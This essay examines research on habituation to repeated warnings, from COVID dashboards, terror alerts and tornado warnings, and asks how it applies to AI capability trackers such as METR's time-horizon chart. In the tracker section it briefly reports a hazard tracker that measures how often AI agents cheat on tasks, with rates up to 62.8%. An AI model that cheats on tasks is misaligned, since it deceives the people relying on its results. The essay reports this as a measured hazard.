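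When a chart shows both whether infections are rising and how common they are, people seem to rely mostly on the direction. Jung and Albarracín (2023), in *How People Use Information About Changes in Infections and Disease Prevalence*, ran four experiments between August 2020 and May 2021. In two of them, each participant saw four graphs that combined rising or falling infections with a higher or lower total. Direction influenced perceived risk and intended precautions more than the total did. In the other two, each participant saw five graphs that all rose or all fell. When the direction was the same in every graph, people relied more on the total, especially if infections were rising.

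Ten thousand daily cases will probably worry people more when cases are rising than when they are falling, even if people's sensitivity hasn't changed. This makes it harder to detect habituation by comparing reactions to the same number at different times.

### Surprise and imagination

Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021), in *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*, tried to help people absorb local figures. In their first study, of 303 people, participants' sense of the risk was probably inaccurate but still predicted whether they followed health guidelines, so correcting it seemed worthwhile. In the second study, conducted online, 735 people imagined a scenario involving COVID-19, then estimated some risks and received feedback based on how common the virus was where they lived.

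People's beliefs and willingness to take risks changed most when the feedback surprised them. Imagining the scenario beforehand made them learn more from a given surprise. The effects were still present one to three weeks later. In MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, Gregory Samanez-Larkin, one of the researchers, concluded that "we need to better humanize data dashboards".

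If surprise is what changes people's minds, however, a repeated figure should lose its effect. A simple learning rule shows why:

$$\text{change in belief} = \alpha \times (\text{figure} - \text{belief})$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much a person learns from a surprise, and the imagination exercise would make it larger. Suppose someone thinks a risk is 10%, the true figure is 40%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first time they see the figure, their belief moves 15 points, to 25%. The second time it moves 7.5 points, and the third time less than 4. Their reaction halves each time because their belief gets closer to the true figure. A larger $\alpha$ makes the first reaction stronger, but later reactions fade sooner.

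Under this rule, a person who no longer reacts to 40% would still react if the figure jumped to 70%, while someone who had lost responsiveness would not. Sinclair and colleagues ran their exercise only once, so it can't show which of these a daily reader would become.

### A yes-or-no record

Slow changes are hard to notice. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make them stand out in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They told people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the two datasets to have equally strong trends.

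People who saw the record of the lake rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, while those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Data from real lakes produced a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7. Across the experiments, which had 799 participants, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This means the average person who saw the lake record gave a higher rating than about two thirds of those who saw temperatures.

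Liu and colleagues think that a yes-or-no record creates an "illusion" of sudden change. In follow-up experiments, they asked 398 people whether the pattern had clearly shifted at some point. SciComm Bites reports that 73% of those who saw the lake record perceived a shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who perceived a shift also thought climate change had had a greater impact, whichever graph they saw.

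But the two graphs differed in subject as well as format. Losing a place to skate is easier to picture than a warmer average, and the researchers acknowledge in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their account of the work, that emotional connection could have contributed to the effect. They also leave open whether the format leads anyone to act. If the illusion is responsible, the graph makes a real trend more noticeable by giving people a false idea of how it happened.

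The format would also work differently for someone who followed the lake year by year. Participants saw eight decades at once, with a run of frozen winters at one end and mostly open water at the other. A resident learns each winter only whether the lake froze that year. Once the lake has stopped freezing, the answer is "no" every year, however much warmer the winters get. People would probably stop noticing a repeated answer that gives them no new information.

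### The hundredth update

All of these experiments presented their charts or figures in a single session. The longest follow-ups, in Bangladesh and in Sinclair and colleagues' study, show that seeing information once can affect beliefs for a week or more, but this doesn't show that a hundredth update would have any effect. Lasting change after one exposure depends on people remembering what they learned, and remembering it well could make the next update less striking.

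A programme in Iwate, a prefecture in northern Japan, did give people information repeatedly. *Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection failed to change future* (Takahashi, Nohara and Kawachi, 2026) analysed five surveys that the prefecture sent through the messaging app LINE between February 2021 and January 2022. Each survey asked about the past week's activities and used the answers to calculate the person's risk of infection. More than 80% of people chose to receive their result, which arrived about a week later. The researchers then compared people's risk with their risk at the next survey, with between 9,385 and 11,907 people in each comparison.

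The results changed direction from one period to the next. Between February and April 2021, people who received feedback had 50% higher odds of moving from low risk to high risk. They seemed more likely to improve between July and October, and less likely to improve between October and January.

The apparent success between July and October is doubtful. The published odds ratios seem to compare people who improved with people whose risk had been low all along. The study's own counts allow a more direct comparison among people who were at high risk in July. By October, 99% of those who had received feedback were at low risk, but so were 97% of those who hadn't. Something other than the feedback must have lowered nearly everyone's risk. The reversal that winter is based on very few people, since only 19 of those at high risk in October had received no feedback.

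People also chose whether to receive their results, and those who said yes may have differed from the rest in how careful they were or how much risk they expected to take. Takahashi and colleagues did not compare people getting their first result with people getting their fourth. That comparison would be more direct evidence about habituation, though the people who kept asking for results might be the ones who still found them useful.

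## What happened to other warnings that were always on?

COVID-19 figures kept changing, so they can't show how people respond to the same warning repeated many times. Some other warnings come closer to that. The US government left its terrorism threat level at one colour for years, Southern California sometimes had smog alerts two days in a row, and researchers have shown people the same computer security warnings day after day. Twitter data also give some idea of how long people take to see unusual weather as normal, although nobody issues the weather as a warning.

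### A threat level that stayed yellow

From March 2002 to April 2011, the US government published a national terrorism threat level. The five levels were green (low), blue, yellow, orange and red (severe). According to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, the colour reflected how likely an attack was and how serious it could be, and each level triggered specific actions by federal, state and local agencies.

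The scale began at yellow. On 10 September 2002 the government raised it to orange because a captured al-Qaeda operative had described attacks timed for the anniversary of 9/11. It lowered the level two weeks later, according to the *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over the scale. The national level last changed in January 2004, when it returned to yellow, so an American who checked it in 2005 and again in 2010 would have seen the same color. DHS went on adjusting the level for particular sectors, and in November 2010 its *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines. DHS never used green or blue, according to Wikipedia's *Homeland Security Advisory System*.

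But people were ignoring the scale well before it got stuck, so years of unbroken yellow can't have been the original problem. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the Gilmore Commission, which Congress had set up to review preparations for terrorism, concluded in 2003 that the system had "become largely marginalized". The government was still changing the level every few months then. Some governors and mayors declined to raise their own levels when the federal government did, and many groups complained that the alerts didn't say what kind of attack to expect or where.

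In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a task force 60 days to review the system. Its members agreed that "at its best, there is currently indifference" to the scale, and at worst a disturbing lack of public confidence, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that the scale had worked reasonably well for first responders but poorly for the public. The first responders resemble the hospital managers who used the Johns Hopkins dashboard to plan their workloads. People who have something specific to do at each level can keep using a warning after everyone else has lost interest in it.

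The task force also found that DHS had no staff dedicated to running the system in a crisis. It recommended that the department set criteria for issuing an alert, according to passages reproduced by Security Debrief. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government could check whether a yellow alert was justified.

Habituation would produce indifference, but indifference is also a reasonable reaction to a colour that hardly changes and comes with no instructions. The lack of confidence sounds more like distrust. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) blamed inconsistent messages and an apparent lack of coordination within the government. The scale is therefore good evidence that people can come to ignore a permanent warning, though it does little to establish why.

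The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began in April 2011. It had no permanent level, and officials were to issue alerts only when there was a credible threat. An "elevated" alert meant a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert meant one that was also specific and impending. Every alert had an end date, which officials could extend if they had new information, according to Salisbury University's *Homeland Security*.

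The new system issued no alerts in its first four years, so that period can't show whether people respond better to rare alerts. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis on the two systems, wrote that the new one "has been silent since its inception". Its high threshold had left officials without a way to describe a danger that was real but not specific. In December 2015 DHS added a third kind of notice, the "bulletin", for general trends that did not meet the threshold for an alert. The first bulletin stayed up for six months, until June 2016, according to ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015).

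### Smog alerts on consecutive days

Smog alerts test repetition more directly, because they sometimes came two days in a row. Graff Zivin and Neidell (2009), in *Days of haze*, studied how these alerts affected discretionary outdoor activities in Southern California. Any response on the first day of alerts had largely disappeared by the second consecutive day.

Graff Zivin and Neidell attribute what looks like very fast habituation to the increasing difficulty of postponing activities. A family can easily move a picnic from Saturday to Sunday. If there is another alert on Sunday, the next chance may be a week away, so they go anyway, though they may be just as worried about the smog as they were the day before.

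Postponement could also hide a response to the second day's alert. Suppose a park normally has 1,000 visitors a day, and each alert makes 200 of them put off their visit until the next day. If there are alerts on Saturday and Sunday, 800 people come on Saturday. On Sunday 200 of the usual visitors stay away, but the 200 from Saturday come, so the park has 1,000 visitors and the second alert seems to have had no effect.

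A break between alerts would not show which explanation is right, because people might respond again afterwards in either case. A habituated response should come back after a few days without alerts, which is called spontaneous recovery. But a family that has had its picnic during the break may also be more willing to postpone the next one. Researchers would instead have to measure a response that doesn't require people to give anything up, such as how worried they say they are or how long they look at the alert.

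### Security warnings that people see every day

Experiments on computer security warnings can isolate the effect of repetition, because looking at a warning takes almost no effort and the experimenter can keep the danger constant. Attention seems to weaken very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres the second time people saw a warning, and smaller drops after that.

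To see what happens over a longer period, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw the same 40 warnings four times each and rated their severity. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also mixed in pictures of ordinary software that participants hadn't seen before, to distinguish habituation from the tiredness of lying in a scanner.

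The average number of fixations, or times people's eyes came to rest on an image, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. By the study's estimates, it dropped by about three quarters of a fixation over the four showings in a day and rose by a little over a third of a fixation overnight. People therefore recovered roughly half of each day's drop overnight and started each day with fewer fixations than the day before.

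The brain scans also showed overnight recovery at first, but no significant recovery by the fifth day. There is only weak evidence that recovery itself declines over time, which the standard description of habituation predicts. The scans showed no significant downward trend in recovery, and the trend in the eye-tracking data was borderline significant.

Most studies of security warnings last a single session. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, consider such studies valid substitutes for longer ones, because the same pattern held across a working week. A week is still much shorter than the three years the Johns Hopkins dashboard ran.

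#### Ignoring a warning one still believes

Looking less at a warning doesn't matter much if people still obey it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether they do in a second experiment, in which 102 students used an app store on their own phones for three weeks. Every weekday, the students had to choose, install and rank three apps. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were not: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording audio at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of these four, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

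At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76%.

The decline occurred even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with a fixed appearance lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. At that rate, the odds halve after about 26 warnings, or between five and six days. For warnings whose appearance changed, halving the odds would take about 58 warnings. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings, though the evidence for this was weaker.

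After the experiment, the students rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. They were still concerned about their browsing data being sold. This is the clearest case in this comparison of people responding less to a warning while still judging the danger serious.

Some of the decline may have had other causes. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. Finding a replacement for each rejected app was also tedious. But both groups had these reasons to stop heeding the warnings, and the researchers had assigned students to the groups at random, so the final 21-point gap is probably due to the warnings' appearance. Some of the changing warnings were animated, which could have made them more noticeable from the start, but the two groups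 began at the same level and diverged only later.

Habituated people can also miss a change in what a warning says. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. For a dashboard, this would be worse than boredom, because someone could look at the page every day and still miss an important change.

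### How long unusual weather stays unusual

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how many years people keep remarking on abnormal temperatures. They took 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many from each county mentioned the weather each week. They compared these counts with how far the week's temperature was from the local 1981–1990 average for that time of year.

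People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season or unusually hot in a hot, humid one. But in counties where cold weeks had been 3°C colder than the old average for more than five years running, another such week drew no extra tweets. The extra tweets about heat seemed to fade even sooner, although the estimates were less precise.

Moore and colleagues used these results to work out what people were treating as normal. Their answer is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier:

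$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\,T_{y-k}$$

Here $B_y$ is the baseline in year $y$, $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature $k$ years earlier at the same place and time of year, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Temperatures from two to four years earlier have the most weight.

A baseline like this can hide a large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year, and the years in the baseline are on average four years old. This year then seems 0.2°C warmer than normal. Fifty years later the town is 2.5°C warmer, but the year still seems only 0.2°C warmer than normal because the baseline has risen too. When Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the 21st century with high greenhouse gas emissions, on average 26% of years were cooler than people would expect.

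To check whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted to the weather, the researchers looked at the mood of tweets that didn't mention it. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather apparently still bothered people after they had stopped remarking on it.

However, heat makes people uncomfortable whether or not they are thinking about it, so the persistence of bad moods doesn't imply that an alarming number would go on upsetting people for ten years. The study also covers less than three years of tweets, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different histories, not from following the same people over time. It concerns average temperatures, whereas Moore and colleagues think people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

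People can reasonably stop tweeting about weather that has become common, but they would be wrong to conclude that the climate had stopped changing. A simple preliminary analysis found some sign of this mistake. Across counties, belief in climate change was related to how unusual recent temperatures were against the shifting baseline, even after the researchers accounted for warming since the 1980s. The yes-or-no record of whether the lake froze had the advantage of keeping winters from 80 years ago in view.

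### When the warning has been wrong before

People may also respond less to a warning because its source has been wrong. This false-alarm, or "cry wolf", effect is a judgement about the source's reliability, and often a sensible one. It differs from habituation, which can weaken the response even to a source that is always right.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and there is some evidence that these lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. But casualty figures don't show how people responded to the warnings.

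For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a severe weather event. They found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. They estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

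Yet these people didn't seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, and the actual false alarm ratio did not predict their ratings once the researchers accounted for other factors. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

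A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), seems to support that caution. It analysed surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. But the average false-alarm ratio in these counties was about 88%, so the surveys provide little evidence of how people would respond where warnings were usually right.

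LeClerc and Joslyn ran an experiment, which can rule out differences between counties as an explanation. Participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer program. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, but the difference between the two false-alarm rates was also small.

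Those figures also show how hard it is to separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of repetition. The less accurate version of the program recommended salting 11 more times, and nine of those were false alarms. Participants with the worse advice therefore also received about a quarter more of it, so some of their indifference could have been habituation. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same number of warnings and vary only how many came true.

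Issuing fewer warnings does not necessarily protect trust, because forecasters who warn less often will usually miss more tornadoes. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. Explaining errors might help. The UCL Warning Research Centre advises in *False alarms and near misses* (2023) that openness can reduce scepticism and build trust. When Trainor and colleagues did their research, the National Weather Service had no way to tell the public that a particular warning had been a false alarm, or why.

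False alarms probably do make some people respond less, but the effect on behaviour is less certain than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. It also applies less clearly to COVID-19 case counts than to forecasts. A case count records what has already happened, so it can be inaccurate but can't be a false alarm in the way a forecast can. People who lost faith in forecasts of the next wave might have discounted the dashboard too, but that would be distrust carried over from the forecasts, not habituation to the number.

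### Where the cases agree and conflict

In the smog, security and weather cases, people responded less even though the danger had apparently not gone away. The students in the security case still thought the permissions were dangerous, and hot weather still put Twitter users in a bad mood. By summer 2020, people in Hong Kong were also paying less attention to COVID-19 information, but they thought infection was no less likely than before. A tracker's readers may likewise still believe it after they stop responding to it.

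Estimates of how long a response takes to fade range from one repeat viewing to five years. Much of this variation arises because the studies measured different things. Brain activity, cancelled outings and tweets about cold weather need not decline at the same rate, so none of these figures is a general estimate of how long a warning stays effective.

The findings on repetition itself conflict more seriously. Students heeded security warnings less as they saw more of them, but people in counties with more tornado warnings were no less likely to protect themselves. This could be because tornado warnings are about a threat to life, while the security warnings were about apps that sell browsing data, or because even a county with many tornado warnings gets far fewer than five a day. Both explanations fit the laboratory finding that responses to strong or infrequent stimuli weaken more slowly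 with repetition.

Changing the form of a warning helped in only one setting. A new colour or a jiggle kept students rejecting risky apps, but in those warnings the danger and what to do about it were clear. Colour changes on the terrorism scale had little effect in 2002 and 2003, when most people did not know what to do differently under an orange alert.

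## Does the COVID-19 evidence carry over to AI progress trackers?

The best-known AI progress tracker is probably a chart from METR, a non-profit research institute that tests AI models. It shows each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long they take. It then gives the tasks to the model to estimate its time horizon.

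This number is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could finish in two hours.

METR adds models when it has measured them rather than on a fixed schedule, and it skips some. According to its log, it added models on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, from one day to ten weeks apart. The British COVID-19 dashboard published 15 sets of figures in about two weeks when it was daily.

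By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. The update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

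The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. It updates the index periodically as new results come in, which can slightly change the scores of older models.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It measures a hazard, the rate at which AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cheating rate can fall from one model to the next, and a lower rate is better, so this tracker resembles a daily case count more than the other two do, but it is too new for anyone to have got used to it.

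METR and Epoch AI describe their aims in terms of research. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says its work on capabilities is meant to produce better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control over AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index will make it possible to follow trends over longer periods. Neither aim depends on the public staying worried, so keeping public concern calibrated would be an additional purpose for these trackers.

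### Public concern has been high and flat

The share of U.S. adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, METR's original estimate, they grew about thirtyfold in the three years when this share barely changed.

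The survey can't establish that the public has stopped responding, although the result looks that way. Respondents can only say whether they are more concerned, more excited or equally both, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now twice as frightened gives the same answer. The question is also about AI in daily life rather than what the most advanced models can do, and many respondents have probably never seen a tracker. Concern among young adults has also kept rising, even though the total has stayed steady.

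Concern is high by other measures too. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys from 2026 and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In a September 2026 poll that Roser also cites, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. So lack of concern doesn't seem to be the main problem, but it is less clear whether people's concern would change if the evidence did.

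Evidence about attention to the trackers themselves is much thinner. In late February 2026, almost a year after METR introduced the measure, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026) described a tech world that sometimes seemed to follow each update to the chart closely, and said the latest results had turned the mood from "feverish to panicked". This is weak evidence that the chart's followers had not quickly grown numb to it. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) introduced the chart to readers of the forum LessWrong as one they had all seen.

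Neither the surveys nor these anecdotes measure habituation to AI trackers. Researchers would have to follow the same readers through many updates to measure it. For now, the case that readers will habituate rests on a comparison with the pandemic and other warnings.

### How far the comparison holds

An AI tracker resembles the Johns Hopkins dashboard. Both reduce something that most people can't observe directly to a few numbers. Like a running total of deaths, the longest time horizon so far can't fall unless METR corrects it. The data can also become less reliable, as case counts did, and readers who trust a number less have good reason to react to it less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

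Public attention to the pandemic depended heavily on how much news there was, and this finding probably carries over well because it doesn't seem specific to viruses. News coverage may matter even more for AI trackers, because their direct audience is small and passes the numbers on. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of METR's chart, and says that publications covering AI regularly cite it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so it can reach officials who have never visited METR's website. If journalists and experts got bored with the chart, everyone else would hear less about it, even if they were still interested.

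Some members of this audience will probably keep using the chart even if they tire of it. A forecaster or policy adviser may need the latest time horizon for work, much as hospital managers used case counts for theirs.

Media reports can distort the numbers they pass on, though. Coast FM reported that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months, when METR had found only that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling at that rate. A listener who heard the Coast FM claim, but whose chatbot seemed only slightly better, might reasonably stop paying attention because of lost trust rather than habituation.

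The evidence on weaker responses to repeated numbers is harder to apply, partly because AI progress hasn't come in waves. During the pandemic, cases fell and rose again, which gave people a rest and let researchers compare reactions to similar numbers at different times. The record time horizon for AI won't return to two hours, so researchers can't check whether that figure worries people less than it used to. Without lulls, any spontaneous recovery would have to happen in the gaps between updates.

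Progress hasn't been perfectly steady either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three metrics, mostly related to programming and mathematics. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6. Changes of speed like these are the closest equivalent in AI trackers to a new wave of COVID-19.

It is also unclear how often people see the numbers. In the app store experiment, the odds that a student would heed an unchanging security warning halved after about 26 warnings. At METR's rate of about one update a month, a reader would need about two years to see that many. But someone who follows AI researchers on social media may see the same chart several times a day. The animal experiments on spacing also suggest that infrequent updates don't guarantee a fresh response.

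A bigger difference is that AI trackers mostly measure capability rather than harm. Every COVID-19 death was a loss, whereas a longer time horizon could mean faster medical research, easier cyberattacks or both. It therefore isn't obvious how much concern a given number justifies. Psychophysical numbing concerns how people respond to numbers of victims, so it has no direct equivalent for capability measures.

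Capability has no natural unit. Two hundred cases are twice as many as one hundred, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may show only that one model is better than another, not how much better. Time horizons are measured in hours, but equal proportional increases in them can represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a reader would have been sensible to react less to the first.

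People also have less experience to check the numbers against. In a pandemic, they could see whether their neighbours were ill or the local hospital was full, but with AI they can check only what it does for them. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, answers a reader named Jim, who objected to claims of rapid AI progress because he used AI all day at work and saw nothing of the kind. Jim's experience and METR's chart could both be accurate. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work, and METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks. But a person whose daily experience contradicts a chart will probably discount the chart, even though seeing little progress at work is weak evidence about what the best models can do.

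The findings on behaviour carry over least well. Much of the best evidence from the pandemic concerns whether people stayed at home, kept their distance or wore masks. Readers of an AI tracker have no similar everyday precautions to take. They can vote, change career plans or write to a politician, but few would do any of these each time a number doubled. Behavioural fatigue should therefore be a smaller problem, because readers have few demanding routines to tire of. But Americans were indifferent to the terrorism colour scale in part because it came with no instructions, and AI trackers don't come with any either.

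### Ten doublings

Habituation could matter more for a number that grows exponentially than for one that goes up and down. The following is arithmetic, not a forecast. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, so that ten doublings take three years. Let the first doubling raise a reader's concern by one unit, and let each later doubling raise it by a fraction $q$ of the rise before. After $n$ doublings, the total rise is

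$$C_n = 1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{n-1} = \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

for any $q$ below 1. If $q$ equals 1, every doubling has the same effect and the total is simply $n$. The table compares three readers.

| Doublings | Months | Time horizon, as a multiple of the start | Total rise in concern, $q = 0.5$ | Total rise in concern, $q = 0.9$ | Total rise in concern, $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
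| 2 | 7.2 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 8 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 5 | 18 | 32 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 6.51 | 10 |

If a reader's reaction halves with each doubling of the time horizon, their total concern never exceeds twice their reaction to the first doubling. It is close to that limit after 18 months. The tenth doubling adds only about a five-hundredth of what the first did, although the time horizon has by then grown about a thousandfold. A reader who reacts equally to each of the ten doublings ends up five times as concerned. A reader whose reaction shrinks by a tenth each time ends up about a third less concerned than the one who reacts equally.

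No study gives a value of $q$ for AI trackers. The pandemic suggests that repeated halving is pessimistic, since in Japan the response to rising cases fell for three waves and then partly recovered. Reacting equally to every doubling isn't a standard of good judgement, because Fithian's results mean that some doublings are bigger steps than others. One doubling could matter more than all the earlier ones if it made some dangerous task possible for the first time.

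The choice of scale could also affect $q$. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a rise from 150, GPT-5's score, to 200 would mean ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in the time horizon. Readers might well react differently to "up 50 points" and "up a thousandfold", even though both would describe the same progress.

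### When no reaction is the right one

A reader who expects the time horizon to double every 3.6 months learns very little when it does. If they considered the whole trend when they first saw it and became as worried as it warranted, they have no reason to worry more each time it continues. The flat line in the table that looks like habituation could therefore come from a reader whose worry was proportionate from the start.

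Even a reader who isn't yet sure of a trend should react less to each new point that falls on the trend line. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the trend is holding and that it is faltering. The next point is certain to fall on the line if the trend is holding, and has an even chance of doing so if it is faltering. Each point on the line then doubles the odds that the trend is holding, so the reader's confidence rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80% and 89%, in steps of 17, 13 and 9 percentage points. The reader is reasoning correctly, but anyone who saw only the shrinking reactions could mistake them for habituation.

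A reader's level of concern and their responsiveness to new information need separate tests. Suppose the latest time horizon is 32 hours and the next is 64. One reader had predicted 64 and another had predicted 40, and both say they are no more worried than before. Only the second reader's answer suggests a loss of responsiveness, because the first had already expected the result. An update that everyone expected can't test responsiveness, since even a responsive reader will be no more worried after seeing it.

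The first reader's level of concern could still be wrong. A person can correctly extend a line on a chart without thinking about what AI could do if the trend continues that far. Expecting a danger also doesn't make it smaller. Someone who hears on Monday that a storm will hit on Thursday won't be surprised when it does, but they should be indoors by then. Similarly, a fully expected doubling can be a reason to have more safeguards in place, even if it is no reason to revise a forecast.

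Readers also differ in what they expect. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treated the faster growth rate as the main news in METR's latest update. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months, which was informative to anyone who expected that slowdown.

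Experts can be surprised by a trend they know well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record time horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. In February METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

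Cotra clearly responded, but it is harder to say whether the forecast was revised by the right amount. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was compatible with hardly any progress. Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as the fact that the model succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 longest tasks. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is closer to the January forecast than to the revised one, but the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

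Readers generally have better reason to react to a change in the growth rate than to one model's score. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### A new kind of result

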